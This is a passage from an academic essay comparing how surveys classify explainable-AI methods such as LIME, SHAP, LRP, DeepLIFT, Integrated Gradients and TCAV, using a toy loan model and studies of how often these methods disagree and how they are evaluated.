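Angelov and colleagues classify SHAP as "feature-oriented", Belle and Papantonis as "feature relevance", and McDermid and colleagues as "feature importance". Speith finds this variation unfortunate but expects a competent speaker of English to see the connection. He is more concerned about "simplification" and "surrogate", which don't sound like synonyms. A newcomer could conclude from the table that authors classify LIME in three ways, as a surrogate model, a simplification and a feature importance method, although the first two labels mean the same thing. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues file LIME under simplification in their main tree but call it a kind of "linear proxy model" in their second taxonomy, which covers deep learning.

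A list of synonyms would remove most of this confusion. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) goes further, merging the terminology of more than 50 surveys into a single taxonomy and illustrating it with more than 50 methods.

Merging terms takes judgement, though, because labels that look equivalent may not cover the same methods. In his table of comparable category names, Speith matches Angelov and colleagues' "local pixel-based methods" with two categories in other papers, visual explanation and local explanation. The pixel-based label describes LRP only when the input is an image, but Arras and colleagues applied LRP to text. In another row, Speith matches "feature importance" with Samek and Müller's "explaining with local perturbations". He offers this only as an example of a comparable category, but it matches a kind of result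 with a way of functioning. Anyone who treated the two terms as synonyms would wrongly conclude that LRP, which doesn't perturb the input, can't produce feature importance.

### Categories that answer different questions

According to Speith, the classifications of counterfactual explanations and TCAV "do not coincide in the slightest". None of the labels match, but the classifications conflict less than this suggests.

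Belle and Papantonis list counterfactuals as local explanations, while McDermid and colleagues list them as example-based. "Local" describes how much of the model an explanation covers, and "example-based" describes what the user receives. If the bank in the toy loan model tells an applicant that it would have refused someone with an income of 0.4 and no savings, the explanation is both local and example-based. McDermid and colleagues would presumably agree, since they write that example-based methods normally provide local explanations.

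LIME shows even more clearly that several classifications can be true at once. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) describes it as a model-agnostic method that approximates a model locally with an interpretable surrogate, built from perturbations of the input. This description covers applicability, scope, result and functioning without contradiction. If four taxonomies each recorded only one of these facts, a reader could easily think that their authors disagreed.

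Some inconsistencies remain, even within single papers. In their table of methods for different stakeholders, McDermid and colleagues suggest counterfactuals to accident investigators twice, once for explaining a single prediction and once for explaining the whole model. They don't say how counterfactuals would explain a whole model. An investigator could perhaps collect many of them and look for patterns, but then the scope would depend partly on how people use the method.

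*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) separates the way a system generates an explanation from the information its users see. In its list of what an explanation can contain, "counterfactual" and "example-based" are separate entries. But to classify the methods, it adopts another team's taxonomy, in which counterfactuals are a type of example-based method. Both arrangements are defensible, but they give different totals for example-based explanations.

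### TCAV and the meaning of "meta-explanation"

Angelov and colleagues call TCAV a concept model, whereas Samek and Müller call it a meta-explanation. The second label looks like a mistake under Speith's narrow definition of meta-explanation, which covers only methods that work on other methods' explanations. TCAV works on the model itself and doesn't need a heat map or other explanation as input.

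Samek and Müller also apply the term "meta-explanation" to methods that interpret a network through human concepts, such as TCAV. Angelov and colleagues call TCAV a concept model for much the same reason, so the two papers hardly disagree about it. Speith disagrees with Samek and Müller about what "meta-explanation" means.

TCAV's aggregation of local results is only weak support for calling it a meta-explanation under Speith's definition. Its final score is a share of the pictures tested, so it does combine many local results, but it calculates those results itself. If this kind of aggregation were enough, any method that averages over many inputs would be a meta-explanation.

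Speith's narrower definition seems preferable, because Samek and Müller's group combines methods with little in common. They separate these methods elsewhere in their overview, when they list the kinds of information an explanation can contain. There they put TCAV under explaining learned representations, along with network dissection, and SpRAy, which clusters heat maps, under explaining model behaviour.

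### Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients are Speith's most interesting case, because two papers classify them in opposite ways even though both seem to answer the same question. According to his table, McDermid and colleagues consider DeepLIFT perturbation-based but not Integrated Gradients, while Samek and Müller consider Integrated Gradients perturbation-based but not DeepLIFT.

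The conflict over Integrated Gradients comes from two meanings of "perturbation". McDermid and colleagues call a method perturbation-based if it removes, masks or alters one or more features and compares the new output with the original. They put methods that compute gradients in a separate group. Samek and Müller use "local perturbations" for any analysis of how a model responds to local changes, and they explicitly include gradients. They don't name Integrated Gradients, but for the idea of integrating gradients along a path, they cite the paper that introduced the method.

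Within this broad group, they also distinguish gradient methods from "perturbation-based" methods such as occlusion, as McDermid and colleagues do. Both papers therefore treat Integrated Gradients as a gradient method. They differ only on whether gradient methods belong under a larger heading with "perturbations" in its name.

For DeepLIFT, the source doesn't support Speith's table. McDermid and colleagues never call the method perturbation-based. They describe it in their paragraph on gradient-based methods, directly after Integrated Gradients, and say it approximates Integrated Gradients well in most situations. They also describe perturbation-based methods as very slow and DeepLIFT as fast. Speith doesn't explain his classification, but he may have had DeepLIFT's reference input in mind.

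The two methods therefore don't swap classes, but there is a smaller disagreement about DeepLIFT. McDermid and colleagues put it with Integrated Gradients. Samek and Müller separate them, citing DeepLIFT under "leveraging structure" as one of the techniques that the LRP framework can express.

The loan model shows why someone might group the two methods together. Both give income and savings 0.5 each, because both use the ReLU's average slope between the baseline and the applicant. Integrated Gradients finds this average by following the path, and DeepLIFT by dividing the change in the ReLU's output by the change in its input. For a single ReLU $h$ whose input moves from $a$ to $b$, the two calculations must agree, because

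$$\frac{1}{b-a}\int_a^b h'(u)\,du = \frac{h(b)-h(a)}{b-a}.$$

Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT can give different results in networks with several non-linear layers. Integrated Gradients averages the slope of the whole network along the path, while DeepLIFT averages the slope at each ReLU and multiplies these averages. Sarpong and Commey report that DeepLIFT with the rescale rule converges to Integrated Gradients as the changes in the input become small.

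It is equally reasonable to separate DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, because DeepLIFT passes contributions back through the layers by a fixed rule, as LRP does, while Integrated Gradients needs only the gradients. A method can be classified by the quantity it measures or by the procedure it uses, which is also why plain gradients appear in two places.

If DeepLIFT can have only one label, "leveraging structure" is better than the one in Speith's table. One could argue for Speith's label because DeepLIFT runs the network on two inputs and compares the results, as occlusion does. But DeepLIFT's reference input replaces all the features at once, so comparing the outputs gives only the total difference. To divide that total among the features, the method has to go back through the layers. "Leveraging structure" still leaves out the reference input, which strongly affects the scores.

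Sarpong and Commey avoid this problem by letting a method belong to several classes. In their scheme, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients both depend on a reference, but DeepLIFT also depends on a conservation rule and Integrated Gradients on a path. The taxonomy that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues adopted puts DeepLIFT in a class of its own, separate from backpropagation and perturbation methods. That classification is hard to dispute, but a class with only one method doesn't show what the method has in common with others.

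### One name for several procedures

Authors sometimes put the same method in different classes because they have different versions of it in mind. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) describes SHAP as a family of techniques, which includes Gradient SHAP, a relative of Integrated Gradients. McDermid and colleagues classify SHAP as perturbation-based, which is right for Kernel SHAP. But an author who had used only Deep SHAP could just as reasonably classify it as leveraging structure.

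Classifying the versions separately would resolve this with little extra work. The same applies to the different rules of LRP and to any method whose software differs from its published description.

### Do coders agree when they use the same scheme?

The authors in Speith's table all applied their own schemes. A stricter test would give several people the same scheme and the same methods and count how often their answers match. Systematic reviews make this possible, because two or more researchers often code the same material.

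The percentage of matching answers can be misleading, so researchers usually report a coefficient that corrects for chance, such as Cohen's kappa for two coders, Fleiss' kappa for larger groups, or Krippendorff's alpha. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance, kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

The correction would matter a great deal for scope, because local methods are far more common than global ones for complex models, as McDermid and colleagues note. Suppose two coders each label 90 of 100 methods local and 10 global, and they agree on 90 of the methods. By chance they would agree on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$ of them, so kappa is only $0.08/0.18$, or about 0.44. If they had used four categories of functioning equally often, chance agreement would be 0.25, and the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.87.

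No one seems to have published figures of this kind for the dimensions of explainability methods. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues come closest. Four of them screened titles and abstracts and discussed disagreements until Fleiss' kappa exceeded 0.8, but this measures agreement on which papers to keep, not on how to classify the explanations. Three researchers then coded the 82 selected studies and met regularly to reach consensus. They report no coefficient for this stage, whether for scope, format or any other dimension. Discussion probably improved the final codes, but we can't tell from them how often the three disagreed at first. *Tertiary Review on Explainable Artificial Intelligence* also reports no coefficient for its screening, which one author did and two others checked.

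Such agreement figures are not especially hard to produce. *A Tertiary Review of Large Language Model-Based Code Generating Tasks* (2026), which covers software rather than explainability, reports Krippendorff's alpha separately for different fields of its coding form, including 0.75 for language and 0.77 for application type. It also mentions a case where alpha was undefined because all the coders had always given the same answer. Alpha would also be undefined if coders assigned a stage to Speith's seven methods, because all seven are post-hoc and the coders would presumably agree completely. That agreement would not show whether they could apply the distinction to harder cases. A useful test would need some ante-hoc models and some borderline ones, such as a network with built-in attention.

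The reliability of these classifications will remain unmeasured until someone runs a test like this. Speith's table shows that authors can put the same method in different classes, but not how often they would do so if they used the same definitions.

### Which approach leaves the least room for conflict?

Speith's table doesn't directly show whether authors put the same method in the same class, because it mostly compares papers that take different approaches. Only two of the papers, by Angelov and colleagues and by Belle and Papantonis, take the same approach, which is mixed. Both classify LIME and SHAP, and they put each method in the same class, though they word the classes differently. This favours the mixed approach, but two methods are far too few to establish that it is reliable.

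In principle, the mixed approach should allow the most disagreement. LIME fits all four of its main categories, so authors who have to choose one can choose differently without anyone being wrong. The result-based approach has fewer overlaps, but authors can still disagree about whether LIME produces a surrogate or feature importance, and whether a counterfactual is an example. In the functioning-based approach, authors who know exactly how DeepLIFT works can still disagree about whether to classify it by the quantity it measures or by its procedure.

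The conceptual approach leaves the least room for disagreement, at least if it sticks to the core dimensions. Authors classify a method on each dimension separately, so they never have to choose between "local" and "example-based". People can also check some of the classifications. For example, an engineer who doubts that occlusion belongs on the model-specific branch of Paterakis and colleagues' tree can try it on a model that reveals only its outputs.

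Some answers are harder to check. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* calls Integrated Gradients a "grey-box" method because it needs the gradient but no other access to the model's internals. Authors who can choose only between "model-agnostic" and "model-specific" must decide whether that makes it model-specific. Scope can also be disputed. For example, Vilone and Longo list SHAP as global. Clearer definitions and intermediate answers would help in both cases. They would help less with some of the dimensions added to the core, such as whether an explanation fits what its user already believes, because the answer can vary between users.

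## Do methods in the same class behave alike?

Even if authors agreed on which class each method belongs to, the classes would help people compare methods only if a method's class predicted how it behaves. For example, an engineer who gets useless scores from occlusion would like to know whether to try another perturbation method or give up on perturbation altogether. That depends on whether methods that work in similar ways, or produce the same kind of result, also give similar explanations.

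### The toy attributions side by side

The table gives the scores for income and savings in the loan model, with a baseline of (0, 0). The second applicant has the same income as the first but half the savings, for a total of 1.5. The cap still applies, so both applicants score 1.

| Method | Speith's category | Applicant (1, 1) | Applicant (1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Local perturbations | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0 |
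| Shapley values | Local perturbations | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| LIME, equal weights | Local perturbations | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| Gradient times input | Leveraging structure | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| LRP, ε-rule | Leveraging structure | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | Leveraging structure | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.67, 0.33 |
| DeepLIFT | Leveraging structure | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.67, 0.33 |

LRP has scores here because *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* uses a version of the ε-rule that includes a neuron's constant in its total. The inactive neuron then contributes 0 out of 1 to the output instead of 0 out of 0, so it has no relevance to pass on.

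Both categories contain methods whose explanations disagree. Samek and Müller would move gradient times input and Integrated Gradients to the perturbation class, but this wouldn't help, since the explanations from these two also disagree with each other. The result-based approach does no better because all seven methods deliver feature importance and so fall into the same class.

Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT agree on the first applicant although they work quite differently. Sarpong and Commey list all three as complete, meaning their scores add up to the difference from the baseline, and symmetric, meaning they treat interchangeable features equally. Any method with these two properties has to give the first applicant scores of 0.5 and 0.5, so the agreement is not surprising.

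Shapley values differ from the other two for the second applicant, whose features aren't interchangeable. Income adds 1 to the score if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes after savings, so its Shapley value is 0.75. Integrated Gradients follows a straight line, and the total reaches the cap two thirds of the way along it, so each feature gets two thirds of its value.

These examples show that methods in the same class can disagree and that methods in different classes can agree, but not how often either happens with real models.

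### Theorems that link methods across classes

Ancona and colleagues proved that several methods perform the same calculation except for the factor they use at each non-linear step. Each method works back from the output to the input, multiplying by the weights and by these factors. The factors are as follows, where $r$ is the non-linear function at a neuron, $z$ is its input and $\bar z$ is its input on the baseline.

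| Method | Factor at each non-linear step | Final multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | $r'(z)$ | Feature value |
| LRP, ε-rule | $r(z)/z$ | Feature value |
| DeepLIFT, rescale rule | $\dfrac{r(z)-r(\bar z)}{z-\bar z}$ | Difference from the baseline |

If all the non-linear steps are ReLUs, the ε-rule gives the same scores as gradient times input, because $r(z)/z$ and $r'(z)$ are both 1 for positive $z$ and both 0 for negative $z$. The ε-rule also matches DeepLIFT with a baseline of zero if the network has no additive constants and $r(0) = 0$. Every neuron is then 0 on the baseline, so DeepLIFT's factor becomes $r(z)/z$, the same as the ε-rule's.

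The loan network has a constant, so it meets the condition for the first equivalence but not for the second. In the table of scores, LRP agrees with gradient times input but not with DeepLIFT. (Sarpong and Commey require the absence of constants for the first equivalence too, but the original proof doesn't depend on it.) Both equivalences can fail with other non-linear functions. The sigmoid function is 0.5 at $z = 0$, so $r(z)/z$ becomes huge near zero. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP with the ε-rule then failed to produce meaningful scores.

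They have no such theorem for DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, because the product of average slopes generally differs from the average product of the slopes. In their experiments the two methods usually gave very similar results, but not in a recurrent network that multiplies signals together. In that network, DeepLIFT's scores weren't guaranteed to add up to the output's difference from the baseline. Sarpong and Commey cite this paper when they report that the two methods converge for small changes in the input. This is true where the network is smooth, but it isn't very useful, because both methods then reduce to the gradient times the change in the input.

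On a linear model, all these methods give the same scores as occlusion. Each feature's score is its weight times its value, or times the value's difference from the baseline if the baseline isn't zero. Agreement can therefore depend on the model as much as on the methods.

Shapley values are the one member of the additive feature attribution class that has all three properties in Lundberg and Lee's theorem, which *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) lists:

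- Local accuracy: the constant and the scores add up to the model's output.
- Missingness: an absent feature gets a score of 0.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score doesn't fall.

The theorem doesn't specify how to treat absent features, so two people who choose different baselines can both calculate Shapley values and get different scores.

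So methods in this class give explanations of the same form, but their numbers can differ. The theorem gives a reason to expect this, since any method in the class that differs from Shapley values must lack at least one of the properties. LIME with equal weights lacks local accuracy, because its surrogate gives the applicant at (1, 1) a score of 1.25.

LIME can reproduce Shapley values exactly if it uses different weights. For $n$ features, of which $|z|$ are switched on, the weight is

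$$\pi(z) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|z|}\,|z|\,(n-|z|)}.$$

This weight is infinite when all features are on or all are off, so the surrogate must be exactly right in those two cases. In the loan model, it must give 0 for the baseline and 1 for the applicant. The two remaining cases have a weight of ½ each, and the best compromise between them is 0.5 for each feature. Kernel SHAP works this way. The equivalence holds only if the fit covers every combination of features and has no penalty for complexity. In practice, people sample only some of the combinations, so the scores are approximate.

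Sarpong and Commey also compare families of methods by their properties, and in some families the members do share a property. All the path methods they list, which add up gradients along a route from the baseline to the input, are complete. The sum of the scores depends only on where the path starts and ends, although the route affects how that sum is divided among features. All the perturbation methods in their comparison give the same explanation for two networks that compute the same function. They must, because they use only the networks' outputs.

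The gradient and backpropagation family is much more mixed. LRP, DeepLIFT and a few others are complete, but the plain gradient isn't. Sarpong and Commey also report a test in which Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones. Gradient maps changed substantially, as they should, but guided backpropagation maps looked much the same. The two methods differ only in the rule they apply at each ReLU, yet it would have been a serious mistake to trust guided backpropagation because gradients had passed the test.

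### Describing methods by how they remove features

Narrower classes may predict a method's behaviour better than broad ones. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, 2020) covers 26 existing methods that measure features' influence by simulating their removal. It describes each method by three choices: how the method removes features, what model behaviour it examines, and how it summarises each feature's influence. Several of the methods discussed so far belong to this class.

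| Method | How it removes a feature | Behaviour it examines | How it summarises the influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Sets it to the baseline value | One prediction | Drop when only this feature is missing |
| Shapley values, as in the loan example | Sets it to the baseline value | One prediction | Average change over all orders |
| LIME | Switches it off | One prediction | Coefficient in a fitted linear model |
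| Meaningful perturbation | Masks it, for example by blurring | One prediction | Smallest mask that makes the score low |
| Permutation importance | Shuffles its values across a dataset | Accuracy on the dataset | Loss when only this feature is shuffled |

This framework can explain why occlusion and Shapley values disagree in the loan model. They remove features in the same way and examine the same prediction, so the whole difference must come from how they summarise the results. Permutation importance summarises in much the same way as occlusion but differs in how it removes features and what it examines. A feature can therefore score highly on one and not on the other, even though both change one feature at a time.

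In Speith's terms, Covert divides one part of the functioning-based approach along three dimensions. The framework is more precise than a class called "local perturbations", but it covers fewer methods. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020), which presents the same framework, claims to unify a substantial portion of the literature. The framework excludes the plain gradient, for instance, because that method doesn't remove features.

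Sarpong and Commey's five choices also cover gradients and propagation. Their small example shows how much one choice, the baseline, can matter. The model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ and the input is (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature ½. With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives the first feature 0 and the second feature 1, because only the second differs from the baseline. Neither result is wrong, even though the method, model and prediction are the same.

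They conclude that we can learn about the model from a disagreement between methods only to the extent that the methods share their baseline and other choices. They recommend that before we treat a disagreement as real, we check that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, compare their baselines and how they treat absent features, and measure the sampling error.

The checks are sensible, but the principle seems too strong. Occlusion gives the first loan applicant's income a score of 0, while Shapley values give it 0.5. The two methods test different combinations of features, so under this principle their disagreement should reveal little about the model. Yet an engineer who knows how both methods work can correctly infer from the two scores that income matters to the loan model but that something else can replace it. The engineer couldn't infer this from either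 score alone.

### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, began by interviewing 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-one had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction, and 24 said they couldn't directly compare scores from different methods. Instead, they compared the top features, their order and their signs.

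The researchers turned these habits into six measures. One is feature agreement, the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common. Three stricter measures also require the shared features to have the same rank, the same sign or both. Of the last two, one compares the order of all the features and the other compares the order of a chosen set. By any of these measures, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients agree perfectly about the second loan applicant, since both put income first and give both features positive scores.

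They then compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. The data included records of criminal defendants (seven features each) and loan applicants (twenty features each), news articles and photographs. The models ranged from logistic regression to ResNet-18, an image network. Which methods agreed depended heavily on the type of data.

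| Data | Pairs that agreed | Pairs that disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Tables | Gradient and SmoothGrad; gradient times input and Integrated Gradients | Either of the first two with either of the last two |
| News text | Gradient-based methods with one another, in their ranking of words | Kernel SHAP with most others (rank correlation 0.2 to 0.4) |
| Photographs | LIME and Kernel SHAP (rank correlation 0.90) | Gradient-based methods with one another (0.001 for Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad) |

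In the tabular data, the gradient-based methods split into two pairs. Krishna and colleagues call this a dichotomy but don't explain it. The split probably occurs because the gradient and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity, while the other two methods measure contribution.

An example from Ancona and colleagues shows how gradients and contributions to the output can rank features in opposite orders, even in a linear model. Suppose an investor's future capital is $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, with \$100,000 in the first investment and \$1,000 in the second. The second has the larger gradient, 10 against 1.05, so an extra dollar would earn more there. But the first contributes \$105,000 to the total, and the second contributes \$10,000.

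The text results support the functioning-based approach better. Integrated Gradients had the lowest rank correlation with the other gradient-based methods but was still much closer to them than to LIME or Kernel SHAP. But under the strictest measures, most pairs of methods agreed on less than a tenth of the top eleven words.

The photographs are harder to draw conclusions from because LIME and Kernel SHAP scored patches, whereas the gradient-based methods scored individual pixels. Rankings of a few patches are much more likely to match than rankings of many thousands of pixels, so the comparison doesn't show that perturbation methods are more consistent in general. In the news text, where all the methods scored words, Kernel SHAP was further from the other methods than LIME was.

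The feature agreement scores for the defendants also need careful interpretation, because they couldn't fall below 0.6 even if the methods were unrelated. The scores are based on each method's top five of seven features, and any two sets of five from seven share at least three.

Agreement also varied with the model. Methods disagreed at least as much about a neural network as about logistic regression, which fits the theorem that many of them coincide on linear models. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives developers a way to control the amount of disagreement when training a model. If training can change how much two methods agree, a classification of the methods alone cannot fully predict their agreement.

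Krishna and colleagues also gave practitioners pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. When explanations disagreed, people chose Kernel SHAP in two thirds of the cases where it was an option. They may have chosen it partly because it was popular, which isn't evidence that its scores were right.

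This study is several years old, and its text and image models are small by current standards, so its exact figures may not hold for newer models. It also compared only methods that deliver feature importance. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) reports that even very similar methods can produce significantly different counterfactuals. This is less surprising given the loan model, where infinitely many refused cases were equally close to the applicant. Stefanowski also finds that no single method is best and that there are too few comparative studies.

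Neither functioning nor result reliably predicts whether methods agree. All six of Krishna and colleagues' methods share a result class, yet they can still disagree. Functioning predicts agreement fairly well for text but not for tables, where it matters more whether a method measures sensitivity or contribution. That distinction, along with the baseline and how a method removes features, is probably a better guide than any of Speith's classes.

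### What a fair comparison needs

When two methods disagree, a popular way to judge which is better is the deletion test. It removes or alters features in order of their scores, starting with the highest, and records how fast the model's output falls. If the scores identify the features that matter, the output should fall quickly.

For the loan applicant at (1, 0.5), removing income first takes the applicant's score from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0. Removing savings first leaves it at 1 until income is removed too. Methods that rank income first therefore do better on this test. Occlusion, Shapley values, LIME, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT all rank it first, and they get the same result even though they give the features different scores, because the test uses only the ranking.

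This test doesn't apply to counterfactuals, because they don't rank features. Stefanowski lists criteria that suit them better: a counterfactual should change the decision, stay close to the original case, alter few features, avoid impossible changes and describe a realistic case. These criteria can conflict, because the closest counterfactual may be unrealistic, and making it realistic may require more changes. For surrogates, a natural test is fidelity, or how well their predictions match the original model's.

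The result class is useful because it determines which tests apply. Someone who wants to compare LIME with a counterfactual method can't just run a deletion test on both. They need a task that people could do with either explanation, such as working out what a refused applicant should change.

A method's functioning can also bias the test. Samek and Müller warn that deletion tests can't be the only criterion, since it is easy to design a method that directly optimises them, and they give occlusion as an example. Occlusion records the same drop for each feature that the first step of a deletion test measures. If both use the same replacement value, no method can beat occlusion at that step.

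Samek and Müller add that, by other criteria, occlusion did worse than methods such as their own LRP, but the warning doesn't depend on that comparison. Ancona and colleagues, who did not help develop LRP, observed the same advantage when they removed pixels from a picture of a handwritten digit. The pixels that occlusion ranked highest had more effect at first, but after about twenty removals, Integrated Gradients had identified more important ones.

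They explain this with a property called sensitivity-$n$. A method has this property if, for every set of $n$ features, the scores add up to the change in output when all $n$ are removed together. For the applicant at (1, 1), the sums compare as follows.

| Features removed | Actual drop | Sum of occlusion scores | Sum of Shapley, Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either one | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
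| Both | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Occlusion gives the correct score for one feature, while the other methods give scores that are correct only for both features together. No pair of scores could be correct in both rows, because each score would have to be 0 and their sum 1. Ancona and colleagues prove that none of the methods they studied has the property for every $n$ unless the model behaves linearly.

They also measured how closely the sums tracked the actual changes in real networks, using a hundred random sets of features for each input and each value of $n$. Occlusion's results got steadily worse as the sets grew. Whoever designs a test can therefore influence which method wins by choosing how many features to remove at a time. The same problem affects infidelity, a measure that compares the change predicted by the scores with the actual change after a perturbation. Sarpong and Commey give a formula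 for the scores that minimise infidelity for any chosen set of perturbations, so choosing the perturbations also determines the ideal method.

A fair deletion test should at least avoid perturbations that one of the compared methods itself uses. Samek and Müller cite a recommendation to use untargeted perturbations, such as random noise. But noise, like blanking features out, can produce unusual inputs, so the output may fall even when no important feature has been removed.

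A test called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) deals with this by training a new model on data without the top-ranked features and comparing its accuracy with that of a model trained after random removal. ROAR takes a lot of computation, and it tests a different model from the one the method explained. If a feature has a close substitute in the data, the new model can learn to use the substitute, and the original feature will look unimportant even if the old model relied on it heavily.

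It is better to test methods on a model when we already know which inputs it relies on. Samek and Müller describe a task in which a network has to add or subtract two numbers hidden in a sequence of random ones. A network that does this accurately must be using those two numbers, so a good explanation should give them most of the relevance. Sarpong and Commey describe a similar test for text, in which researchers plant a misleading clue, confirm that the model uses it, and check whether the explanation identifies it. Passing such tests doesn't guarantee that a method will work on a more complicated model, but failing them is a strong reason to doubt the method.

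This is much safer than assuming that a model should rely on the object it classifies. The "pointing game" makes that assumption when it checks whether the highest-scoring point of a heat map lies on the object. A heat map that correctly showed the horse classifier relying on a copyright watermark would fail this test.

Comparisons that rely on people's preferences have a similar weakness. Stefanowski describes a survey in which 148 people chose among explanations of animal pictures. All three methods produced heat maps, but the maps' styles differed so much that they confused people in a pilot study. Zofia Frackowiak, who ran the survey for her master's thesis, had to redraw them all in one style. Respondents tended to choose explanations that highlighted what they expected, such as an elephant's trunk or a tiger's stripes, whether or not the network had used those features.

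## Combining the schemes and using them to choose a method

No single classification covers everything people may want to know about a method, so an obvious remedy is to record several side by side. Speith proposes a taxonomy that does this, along with a database and a decision tree to help people find methods. Others have tried to unify the field in different ways, and some have built tools for choosing a method.

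### One record per method

Speith starts from the conceptual approach, with its core dimensions of stage, applicability and scope. He adds functioning and result as dimensions, taking their categories from the functioning-based and result-based approaches. He also includes Vilone and Longo's output format, and lists problem type and input data type as other possible dimensions. The four main categories of the mixed approach therefore belong to different dimensions.

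A method can fall into several categories on one dimension, as LIME does for result. Speith doesn't write out a full record for any method, but his categories are enough to fill one in for LIME and, for contrast, LRP.

| Dimension | LIME | LRP |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Post-hoc | Post-hoc |
| Applicability | Model-agnostic | Model-specific |
| Scope | Local | Local |
| Functioning | Perturbation | Leveraging structure |
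| Result | Surrogate model, feature relevance | Feature relevance |
| Output format | Mixed | Visual |
| Type of problem | Classification, regression | Classification, clustering |
| Input data | Text, images, tables | Images, text |

The main benefit is that the labels different authors gave LIME now fit into one record without contradicting one another. Someone who wants feature scores for a single prediction can also use the record to find both LIME and LRP, then rule out LRP if they have no access to the model's internals.

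Speith adds two output formats, "arguments" and "model", to Vilone and Longo's five. Arguments list the features that counted for and against a decision, a format he thinks suits the way people make decisions. The model format covers methods that produce a model without converting it into numbers, rules or pictures. Architecture modification often produces such a model, which other explainability methods can then be applied to.

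The combined taxonomy is much less useful for telling similar methods apart. The core dimensions left nine of the 21 pairs of recurring methods in a shared cell. Adding functioning and result separates only two of those pairs, LIME and SHAP, and LIME and counterfactual explanations, because only LIME is recorded as a "surrogate model". Separating LIME from SHAP on this basis is questionable, since Kernel SHAP also fits a linear model. The seven remaining pairs include LRP and Integrated Gradients. For the loan applicant at (1, 1), LRP gave income a score of 0 and Integrated Gradients gave it 0.5, and a user could not predict this difference from the methods' records. Adding a column for what the scores measure, or for the baseline, would help more than adding another broad category.

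### Counterfactuals, TCAV and the type of feature

Another of the seven pairs is Kernel SHAP and counterfactual explanations. If the search for a counterfactual uses only the model's outputs, both methods are post-hoc, model-agnostic and local, and both work by perturbation. Speith also classifies the result of both as feature relevance. He puts TCAV in the same category and suggests subcategories for the type of feature. Counterfactuals concern features already in the input, such as income, while TCAV concerns user-defined concepts, such as stripes.

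This works well for TCAV, whose score does measure relevance, and users would learn from the subcategory that they have to supply pictures of the concept. Schwalbe and Finzel instead list TCAV's concept vectors under prototypes, because each vector represents a typical pattern of activity for its concept. But the vectors are an intermediate step, and users usually want the score.

The proposal works less well for counterfactuals. LIME and SHAP also deal with features of the input, so the new subcategory would group counterfactuals with the methods they most need to be separated from. The more important difference is that SHAP scores the features as they are, while a counterfactual changes them. This difference is independent of the type of feature, and a method exists for each of the four combinations. The fourth is CEM-MAF, which explains how an image classifier's decision could have been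 different, in terms of high-level attributes that people recognise. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes an open-source toolkit from IBM Research that includes it.

| | Scores the features | Changes the features |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the input | SHAP | Counterfactual explanations |
| Higher-level concepts | TCAV | CEM-MAF |

Two subcategories for the type of feature are also too few. The patches that LIME scores in a photograph are neither input variables nor defined by the user. Schwalbe and Finzel offer a better set, which distinguishes raw features, derived features such as patches, concepts with a meaning, and abstract features such as generated prototypes. They also list counterfactuals separately from feature importance. Their scheme therefore separates all four methods in the table, while Speith's proposal separates only the rows.

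### Should fidelity be a dimension?

Speith also considers adding fidelity, which is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does. He reasons that a faithful explanation of a failure matters more when the stakes are higher, and that in some cases only an ante-hoc model may be good enough. He expects model-agnostic methods to have lower fidelity than model-specific ones because they don't use the model's internals.

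Model-specific methods are not necessarily more faithful to the model than model-agnostic ones. A counterfactual found by a model-agnostic method can be exactly true of the model, and anyone can confirm it by running the model once. Guided backpropagation is model-specific, yet its heat maps hardly changed when the model's weights were randomised.

Fidelity is also hard to express as a single value for each method. SHAP's additive model is more accurate than LIME's equal-weight surrogate for the applicant at (1, 1), but the two have the same average error across that case and the three in which income, savings or both are missing. Fidelity depends on the settings too, since Laugel and colleagues made a surrogate agree better with its model just by changing where they sampled.

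Schwalbe and Finzel treat fidelity as a metric to be measured for a particular explanation system. They pair it with coverage, the share of the input space where an explanation holds with high fidelity. This seems the better arrangement. A record could still list the kind of check a method allows. An ante-hoc model needs none, a counterfactual needs one query, and a surrogate needs a comparison over many inputs. These requirements don't change from one dataset to the next, so a hospital or a bank could use them to plan how much testing to do.

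### A survey of surveys

Schwalbe and Finzel built their taxonomy from other people's. They searched Google Scholar, looked through the first 300 results of each search, and analysed more than 70 surveys published up to early 2021 for any property that could distinguish one method from another. They arranged these properties by the steps of building an explanation system:

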